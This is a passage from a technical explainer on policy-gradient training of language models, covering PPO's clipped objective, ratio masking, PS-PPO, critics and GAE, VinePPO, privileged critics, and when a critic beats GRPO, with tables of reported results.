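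The correction is approximate, because an exact one would also include the ratios of the other tokens in the response. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the exact correction is unstable for long texts, since small mismatches compound. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, their product would be about 21,000.

Maximising $\rho_t A_t$ with no limit would reward ever larger changes to the policy. PPO therefore maximises

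$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised this to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, which the clip function reduces to 1.2. If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token gets no further push upwards. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is the unclipped term, −1.3, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down. The table also shows the case in which the probability has fallen to 0.07.

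| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Weight on $\nabla \log \pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

A token loses its gradient only if its probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the token keeps its gradient no matter how far the probability has moved. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) writes this rule as a mask that multiplies each token's update by 0 when $A_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0$ and $|\rho_t - 1| > \epsilon$, and by 1 otherwise.

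The ratio can still move outside the clipping range. If the token's probability reaches 0.13, clipping does not bring it back down to 0.12, and updates for other tokens can raise it further because all tokens share the same network.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy gave 0.74 at best. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. But these policies were tiny networks that began with random parameters, so a pretrained language model may not need a clip or penalty as much.

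### The first update is REINFORCE with a baseline

The chain rule for logarithms gives $\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. At the first update after sampling, the current policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is exactly 1 and lies inside the clip range. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,(\rho_t A_t)\Big|_{\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{old}}} = A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

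which is the REINFORCE gradient with a baseline. If $A_t$ were the sample's reward minus the greedy response's reward, this would be the SCST update. PPO therefore differs from SCST in that it reuses each batch, clips the later updates, and normally takes its advantages from a critic. It computes those advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which combines the critic's predictions at successive tokens.

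The ratio starts at 1 only if the software reproduces the recorded probabilities. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, prevents this, so Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) disabled it in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

### What PPO needs to run

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO with a reward model can require holding four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Training updates the policy and the critic, so they need memory for gradients and optimizer data as well as weights, while the reference and reward models need memory only for their weights. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to the CPU when training a policy with 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model is unnecessary if a program checks the answers, and the reference model can be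 left out if there is no KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues were reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on TL;DR, a task in which a model summarises Reddit posts. They sampled 512 summaries at a time, made four updates on each batch with a clip range of 0.2, and went through a million summaries, or about 7,800 updates. Several other choices in their code and in OpenAI's earlier code have little to do with the PPO formula but affect the result:

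- *Reward normalisation.* A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the pretrained model.
- *Whitening.* The code subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. This resembles GRPO's normalisation, but it covers a batch of many prompts instead of one prompt's group. The code can also divide the rewards by their standard deviation while keeping their mean, and this option made the summaries shorter.
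- *Initialisation.* Huang and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which already has some ability to judge summaries. The 2019 code set the weights of the critic's output layer to zero, so its first predictions were all 0.
- *Unfinished text.* The reward model had learned to score only complete summaries, so any summary without an end marker received a fixed score of −1.

PPO's updates also depend on how the optimizer is implemented. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes reproducing OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow code in PyTorch. Both are neural network frameworks that include the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant. In PyTorch that constant is effectively much smaller early in training, so the first steps are larger. After two epochs on identical data, the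 clip was active on 2.0% of tokens with PyTorch's Adam and on 0.5% with TensorFlow's. The largest ratios were 1.81 and 1.23, respectively, so both overshot the clip range's upper limit of 1.2. With the small GPT-2 model the two versions of Adam performed about equally well, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced sharp early jumps away from the original model.

The clip also doesn't limit slow drift over many batches, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with four random seeds, and two of the runs drifted very far from the starting model. Those two runs got higher rewards than the others, but their summaries ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 chose these summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

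### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO in 2024

By early 2024, PPO was the standard method for training against a reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that most of its components were unnecessary for this. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their Llama model, the most likely token at each step after the first had about 60% of the probability. They therefore expected few of the destructive updates that PPO is designed to prevent.

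They tested this on the TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), using Pythia-6.9B for both and Llama-7B for the dialogues. The reward was a reward model's score with a KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with the ones in the dataset. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
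| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Per-token policy gradient, learned baseline, no clip | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, but it also trained on more responses per prompt. REINFORCE with a running average is a closer match for PPO, and it still beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

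The clip was active less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. This is unsurprising because every method took only two gradient steps per batch, and the ratio is always 1 at the first step. The result shows only that the clip is unnecessary when the data is nearly fresh.

The size of PPO's deficit is less convincing than its direction. On the dialogues, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for four-sample RLOO and 47.2 for REINFORCE. Such short replies suggest a poorly tuned run and could explain much of the 32.0% win rate. Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR with PPO, and their best model won nearly 80% of comparisons with the human summaries. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4, so the figure is not directly comparable with 67.6%, but it suggests that PPO can do better than it did here. Ahmadian and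 colleagues tested only rewards from human preferences, so their comparison does not directly test PPO with binary rewards.

### Masking extreme ratios

Large runs since then often train on staler data. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) describes generating one large batch and splitting it into smaller ones for successive updates. *GLM-5* (2026) describes running generation and training separately for long coding and search tasks, because waiting for the slowest rollout would leave GPUs idle. A rollout may therefore come from a policy that is several updates old. Ratios can differ from 1 even with no updates in between, because generation and training usually run on different software, which can compute different probabilities from the same weights.

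*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the standard clip gives no protection when the ratio is far above 1 and the advantage is negative, because the objective then uses the unclipped term. Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.001, the training software gives it 0.05, and the advantage is −1. The ratio is 50, so the token's update has a weight of −50. Such a strong push downwards would be reasonable if the policy really had made a bad token 50 times more likely, but it is a large error if the ratio comes from a numerical mismatch.

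A common remedy is to drop every token whose ratio falls outside a set range, whatever the sign of its advantage. *InftyThink+* (2026) used one such method, IcePop, to stabilise GRPO in long reasoning runs. GLM-5's developers also apply a two-sided limit, and divide by the probabilities recorded during generation so they don't need to store old copies of the policy. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a two-sided mask would drop the token whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.13 with a negative advantage, while PPO would keep correcting it. Developers accept losing some valid corrections to avoid very large wrong ones. *Let It Flow* (2025) combined a token mask with REINFORCE, so masking does not depend on PPO's objective.

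DeepSeek's developers instead mask a whole response if its advantage is negative and the current policy has diverged too far from the one that sampled it. They reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make. They report that this stabilised some otherwise unstable training setups. *CARM* (2026) also keeps or drops whole responses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still masks single tokens, but it tightens the limit when earlier tokens in the response have diverged a lot, and it gives more weight to divergence near the start.

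*Trust Region Masking* notes that these token masks delete parts of the gradient but do not reduce the mismatch between the two policies, so they do not restore the theoretical guarantee that each update improves the policy. The evidence for the masks is mostly empirical, and often comes from experiments that also change other parts of the method. For example, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistently better results than GRPO on reasoning and coding tasks with a two-sided mask, but its method also replaces GRPO's groups with single rollouts and a better-trained critic.

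### Dropping tokens to save compute

Hwang and Kim (2026) also leave out tokens in *PS-PPO*, but they do so to reduce the computation each update needs. They observed that the outcome of a long solution is often decided well before it ends. They cut correct solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the three-quarter mark and sampled 32 new endings for each. Only 7.1% of these solutions had a success rate below 0.8 from that point, so training on the last quarter often adds little.

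Their method, prefix-sampling PPO, still generates and scores complete responses. For each response it then draws a random cutoff $H$, and the update covers only the tokens up to that point. Later positions have a lower chance of inclusion, so the method divides each included token's gradient by $\xi_t$, the probability that the cutoff falls at or after position $t$:

$$\hat{g}(y) = A \sum_{t \le H} \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\xi_t}.$$

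Here $A$ is the response's advantage, and the full update averages $\hat{g}$ over the group.

A position that is kept in one response out of four gets a weight of 4, so its average contribution is the same as without the cutoff. This adds variance. To limit it, the method is more likely to include positions where the outcome is still uncertain and gradients tend to be large, while holding the average cutoff to a budget, normally 128 tokens. Reducing the budget to 64 lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 37.9% to 34.0%, while raising it to 512 did not improve accuracy.

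Cutting off the end of the text saves more computation than dropping scattered tokens. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), which uses the same reweighting, explains that scattered masks reduce the computation needed for gradients, but not necessarily the computation needed to run the network over the text. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the network still has to process nearly all of them.

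PS-PPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but has no critic, and it takes its advantages from groups of eight rollouts. Hwang and Kim compared it only with other critic-free methods, including GRPO, Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clip limit among other changes. The comparison also included a version of DAPO that updates only "forking" tokens, where the policy's next-token distribution is most spread out, and S-GRPO, which updates a fixed prefix plus a random selection of later tokens. The results therefore do not show how PPO with a critic would have done.

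Hwang and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both kinds of reward. The binary reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The continuous rewards were a reward model's score for helpfulness and a classifier's score for positive film reviews. Each figure below is an average over either six mathematics benchmarks or the two writing tasks.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy (%) | Writing, reward |
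|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 5.59 |
| RLOO | 22.9 | 6.81 |
| GRPO | 23.6 | 7.26 |
| Dr. GRPO | 24.1 | 7.79 |
| S-GRPO | 25.3 | 7.09 |
| DAPO, forking tokens | 25.9 | 7.78 |
| DAPO | 26.0 | 8.13 |
| PS-PPO | 26.0 | 7.85 |

The ranking is only partly the same for mathematics and writing. DAPO and PS-PPO lead on both and RLOO comes last, but S-GRPO beats GRPO on mathematics and loses to it on writing. The same reversal appears with the Qwen models. DAPO and PS-PPO do about equally well on mathematics, but DAPO leads on writing by 0.28 points, well above the variation of about 0.05 between repeated runs. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PS-PPO averaged 37.9% on mathematics and DAPO 37.4%, but the whole difference comes from a single question on AIME 2025, a 30-question competition.

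RLOO's last place is weak evidence against its baseline, because RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor. The two still differ by nearly a full point on writing, so something else in the implementations must account for the gap, such as the clip, the step size or how each averages over tokens.

The reductions in time and memory from PS-PPO are clearer than the differences in score. On mathematics, an update took 1.77 seconds with PS-PPO and 3.23 with DAPO, not counting generation. When Hwang and Kim raised the maximum response length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the times were 2.39 and 7.78 seconds. On the writing tasks, training the Llama model took 4.4 hours and 45.7 GB of GPU memory with PS-PPO, and 11.3 hours and 77.9 GB with DAPO.

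PS-PPO may fall behind on writing partly because of how it chooses cutoffs. Its uncertainty estimate requires binary outcomes, so Hwang and Kim convert each continuous score into a random 0 or 1, using the sigmoid function to set the probability of a 1. (The policy update still uses the original score.) The helpfulness scores averaged 4.71 before training, and the sigmoid of 4.71 is 0.99. If the conversion used these raw scores, nearly every response would count as a success, and the method would have almost no information about where in a response the outcome was still uncertain.

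## Training a critic to predict reward

A group baseline gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces them along with the useful ones. A critic can assign credit to individual tokens because it predicts the reward again after each one, and a rise or fall in its prediction indicates which tokens helped or hurt. It also works with a single rollout per prompt. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model, with an output layer that produces one number instead of a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

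### What the critic has to learn

Let $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ be the *prefix* at position $t$, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The critic tries to predict the prefix's *value*, the expected reward if the policy continues from there:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \mid s_t \right].$$

The value of a prefix is the probability of eventual success when the reward is binary and the expected final score when it is continuous.

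In the "7 × 8" example, the four responses begin with different words, so the first word settles which response the policy will give. A perfect critic for correctness would predict 0.40 before the first word and 1 after "That", which begins a correct answer. "That" would get an advantage of +0.60, and the remaining words would get 0. For formality, the prediction would rise from 0.73 to 0.80, so "That" would get +0.07 and the remaining words 0.

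The simplest way to train a critic $V_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ is to minimise its squared error against the final reward at every position:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - r(x,y)\big)^2 \right].$$

The mean reward is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. With enough rollouts, the critic therefore approaches the probability that the reward is 1, even though every binary target is 0 or 1.

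Early prefixes carry little information about the outcome. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, use a standard identity that makes this precise:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r \mid x) = \operatorname{Var}\big(V^\pi(s_t) \mid x\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid s_t) \mid x\big].$$

The first term on the right is the part of the reward's variance that the prefix explains, and the second is the part that remains unpredictable. At the first token the prefix is just the prompt, so the first term is zero and even a perfect critic can only predict the average reward. A large group of rollouts provides the same estimate without a critic, so a critic can improve on a good group baseline only at later tokens.

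The values the critic has to predict also change as the policy trains. A critic that has learned the values of a policy with a 30% success rate will predict values that are too low once the policy reaches 50%. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate so that the critic could keep up with these changes.

### Generalised advantage estimation

A critic's predictions give two obvious estimates of the advantage for token $t$. The first, $r - V(s_t)$, subtracts the prediction from the final reward. It is noisy because the reward also depends on every later token. The second, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, subtracts the prediction just before the token from the prediction just after it. It is much less noisy, but only as accurate as the critic. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage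 Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) developed it for simulated robots.

When the only reward comes at the end, the change in prediction at each step is

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = r - V(s_T).$$

Adding up $k$ consecutive changes cancels all the predictions in between:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \delta_{t+l} = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

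If the sum reaches the end of the response, the result is $r - V(s_t)$. GAE averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The change $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. The advantage is therefore

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

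Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the change at the token itself, and $\lambda = 1$ gives $r - V(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is an ordinary baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. With a lower $\lambda$, the critic's predictions partly replace the outcome, so its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. This use of predictions is called *bootstrapping*.

PPO implementations often use $\lambda = 0.95$, which suits robots that receive rewards throughout an episode. In a language model's response, only the last change in predicted reward includes the actual reward. If the response has 1,000 tokens, that change is weighted by $0.95^{999}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-23}$, at the first token, compared with 1 when $\lambda = 1$.

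*Length-adaptive* GAE, from the VAPO paper, raises $\lambda$ for longer responses. The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$. Yue and colleagues set this sum to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $L$, which gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. For 1,000 tokens, the settings in this section give:

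| Setting | $\lambda$ | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.95 | $6 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| Fixed | 0.99 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.98 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.99 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.9993 | 0.51 |
| Fixed | 1 | 1 |

VAPO used $\alpha = 0.05$, so the advantages of early tokens still depended almost entirely on the critic. But the formula based each token's advantage on roughly the next 50 tokens in a 1,000-token response and the next 500 in a 10,000-token response, compared with about 20 at any length when $\lambda = 0.95$.

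### Starting the critic well

PPO with default settings can fail badly on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, and soon after training began, its responses got shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the collapse to two problems with the critic.

The first problem was that developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the text gets longer, regardless of its quality. GAE credits each rise to the latest token. Early tokens accumulate more of this false credit than late ones, which Yuan and colleagues blame for the shorter responses. Their remedy is *value pretraining*, which trains the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy before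 reinforcement learning begins.

The second problem was the critic's training target. Many implementations use $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, where the advantage comes from GAE and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic before the update. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, the reward hardly reaches early positions, so there the critic mostly learns to reproduce its own old predictions. With $\lambda = 1$ the target is simply the final reward. The combined method, VC-PPO, uses 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy. The ablations, with responses limited to 8,000 tokens, gave these accuracies on AIME, a mathematics competition:

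| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so the policy benefited from some bootstrapping once the critic was reasonably accurate. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest the drop at 150 was due to overfitting. With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. On science questions and programming problems, the two methods were within a point of each other.

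VAPO kept both repairs and added length-adaptive GAE along with several changes unrelated to the critic. Yue and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Looser upper clip limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
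| Cross-entropy term on correct responses | 54 |
| Several rollouts per prompt | 55 |

The three fixes to the critic were among VAPO's most important components. Without value pretraining, VAPO did little better than ordinary PPO, which scored 5%. Three full VAPO runs peaked at 60% to 61%. DAPO, which has no critic, scored 50% with the same base model. The critic accounts for only part of this 10-point gap, because VAPO also used the cross-entropy term, and without it the gap would have been 4 points.

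Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that most critics can output any number, even when the reward must lie between 0 and 1. To test for such problems, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should solve nearly all of them. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an unrestricted critic predicted values outside the possible range and training became unstable. Passing the critic's output through an arctangent, rescaled to the reward's range, fixed both problems. They also stopped dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, because the true advantages should shrink towards zero near the end of training, and the division then scales the remaining noise back up.

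Their experiments also show that *explained variance*, the usual measure of a critic's quality, can be misleading. It is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets, so 1 means perfect prediction. When the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, explained variance rose almost to 1 while the policy's training was still unstable.

### Sampling continuations instead

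A language model can restart from any prefix, so averaging the rewards of several sampled continuations gives an estimate of the prefix's value. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used these estimates in place of a critic. They split each solution into reasoning steps, sampled nine continuations from the start of each step, and set the advantage of every token in a step to the change in average reward over that step. They did not train the policy on the continuations.

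They also used sampling to check PPO's critic. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, they averaged 256 continuations per prefix to get a nearly exact value. The critic's explained variance was high, at 0.7 to 0.9 across their tasks. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic rated the best one highest barely more often than chance for most of training. A critic can have high explained variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones and detecting solutions that have already gone wrong, but assigning credit to individual steps requires comparing steps within a single solution.

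By the end of training, 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. Averaging the rewards of nine continuations was this accurate 70% to 90% of the time throughout training. When the true value is 0.5, such an average is always off by more than 0.05, since the closest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy of these averages therefore suggests that most prefixes were already nearly certain to succeed or fail.

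Sampling made each iteration up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. It also saved the 112 GB of GPU memory that the larger model's critic and its optimizer needed. The experiments used fairly short mathematics solutions. An agent that takes fifty actions per task would need continuations from many more points, and each could run for thousands of tokens.

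He and colleagues reduce this computation by branching only at the few steps where the policy is most uncertain. They restore a saved copy of the agent's environment, run alternative actions to the end, and compare the outcomes from the same branch point. They report gains of 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points over GRPO and RLOO at matched compute on shopping, household and coding tasks. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased covers only the branch points. Steps before a branch receive a discounted share of the later advantages. These advantages average to zero whatever the earlier step was, so the share adds noise but no information about whether that step helped.

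### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. In mathematics, it could receive the reference answer and only have to judge whether the solution is heading towards it. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls this a *privileged* critic. With $\lambda = 1$ it adds no bias, provided the extra information is independent of the current token given the prefix. A reference solution satisfies this condition, as do the other responses in a group and their rewards, but feedback on the response's own ending does not.

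A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on puzzles, predicting program inputs and outputs, and Sudoku. It earned higher training rewards with the privileged critic, which sees the solution, than with the plain critic in every setting. The privileged critic also beat the group mean in every setting where the two were compared. The improvement was largest on Sudoku, where the plain critic did worse than the group mean. To judge a move in a half-filled grid, a critic without the solution practically has to solve the puzzle itself.

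A poorly trained critic can be a worse baseline than the group mean, especially early in training. To guard against this, Venkatraman and colleagues propose Tether, a weighted average of the leave-one-out baseline and the critic's prediction. The weight on the critic starts at zero and rises if the critic has predicted recent rewards better than the leave-one-out baseline did. Tether outperformed the plain critic on all four tasks they tried, but still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

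Better predictions do not always produce a better policy. In Qi and colleagues' small test, showing the critic the answer sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that a privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in mathematics rewards by the last token, compared with 53% for a plain one. But the two resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems.

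### When a critic pays off

Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, so they don't show how much the result depends on it. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size $B$ (the number of rollouts per policy update), reliance on the critic and the type of task in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same masked objective, so "PPO" here means critic-based advantages, not PPO's clipped objective. The critics were privileged and learned from final rewards. The length-adaptive formula determined $\lambda$ from $\alpha$.

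Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers largely ignore its size. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat{g}$ the estimate from one rollout. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, and *noise scale* is the estimate's variance relative to its squared average:

$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{g})}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}]\|^2}.$$

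For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. If GRPO has the higher alignment and PPO leads at small batches, GRPO overtakes at

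$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G - k\,\nu_P}{k - 1}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{c_G}{c_P}\right)^2,$$

where the subscripts $G$ and $P$ stand for GRPO and PPO.

In an invented example, PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 128 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 8,192 rollouts, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two methods have equal expected cosines at about 2,170 rollouts.

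Longer tasks should move the crossing point to larger batches. For a reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues show that the variance of a plain REINFORCE gradient can grow in proportion to the number of actions, because each action adds its own random gradient while the reward stays the same size.

They first tested this on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run, with a continuous score at the end of each episode. The table gives the smallest batch size at which GRPO led or tied and continued to do so at every larger size tested. A lead means a difference of more than two standard errors.

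| Task | Actions per episode | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
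| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | n/a | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agent | n/a | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches when episodes were longer and when PPO relied less on bootstrapping. In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping entirely by setting $\lambda = 1$ gave a score within 0.004 of that for $\alpha = 1.5$ on a 0-to-1 scale, so a critic can be useful purely as a baseline.

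With about two million rollouts, Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient of these small policies almost exactly. The formula predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO in HalfCheetah, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

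The language-model experiments followed the same pattern. One trained Qwen2.5-3B on single-answer mathematics problems, and the other trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by running commands in a terminal, with up to 64 turns per task. The scores are percentages, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
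|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | n/a | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | n/a | 37.5 | 38.8 |
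| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | n/a | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update and $\alpha = 0.5$ matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 added to a single run, PPO would use less than half of GRPO's compute. With 2,048 rollouts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO scored best at a batch size of 1,024, and no larger batch with either method meaningfully improved on that score.

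The critic's benefit may be exaggerated in the smallest mathematics batches, because GRPO used groups of two when the batch size was 4. With a binary reward, a group of two has at least a 50% chance of a tie, and a tie produces no update. The terminal comparison used groups of 16 throughout, but it had only one training run per setting, so its standard errors do not include the variation between runs. Both language-model experiments used small models, and the gradient measurements that support the explanation come from the control tasks.

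### The case for each side

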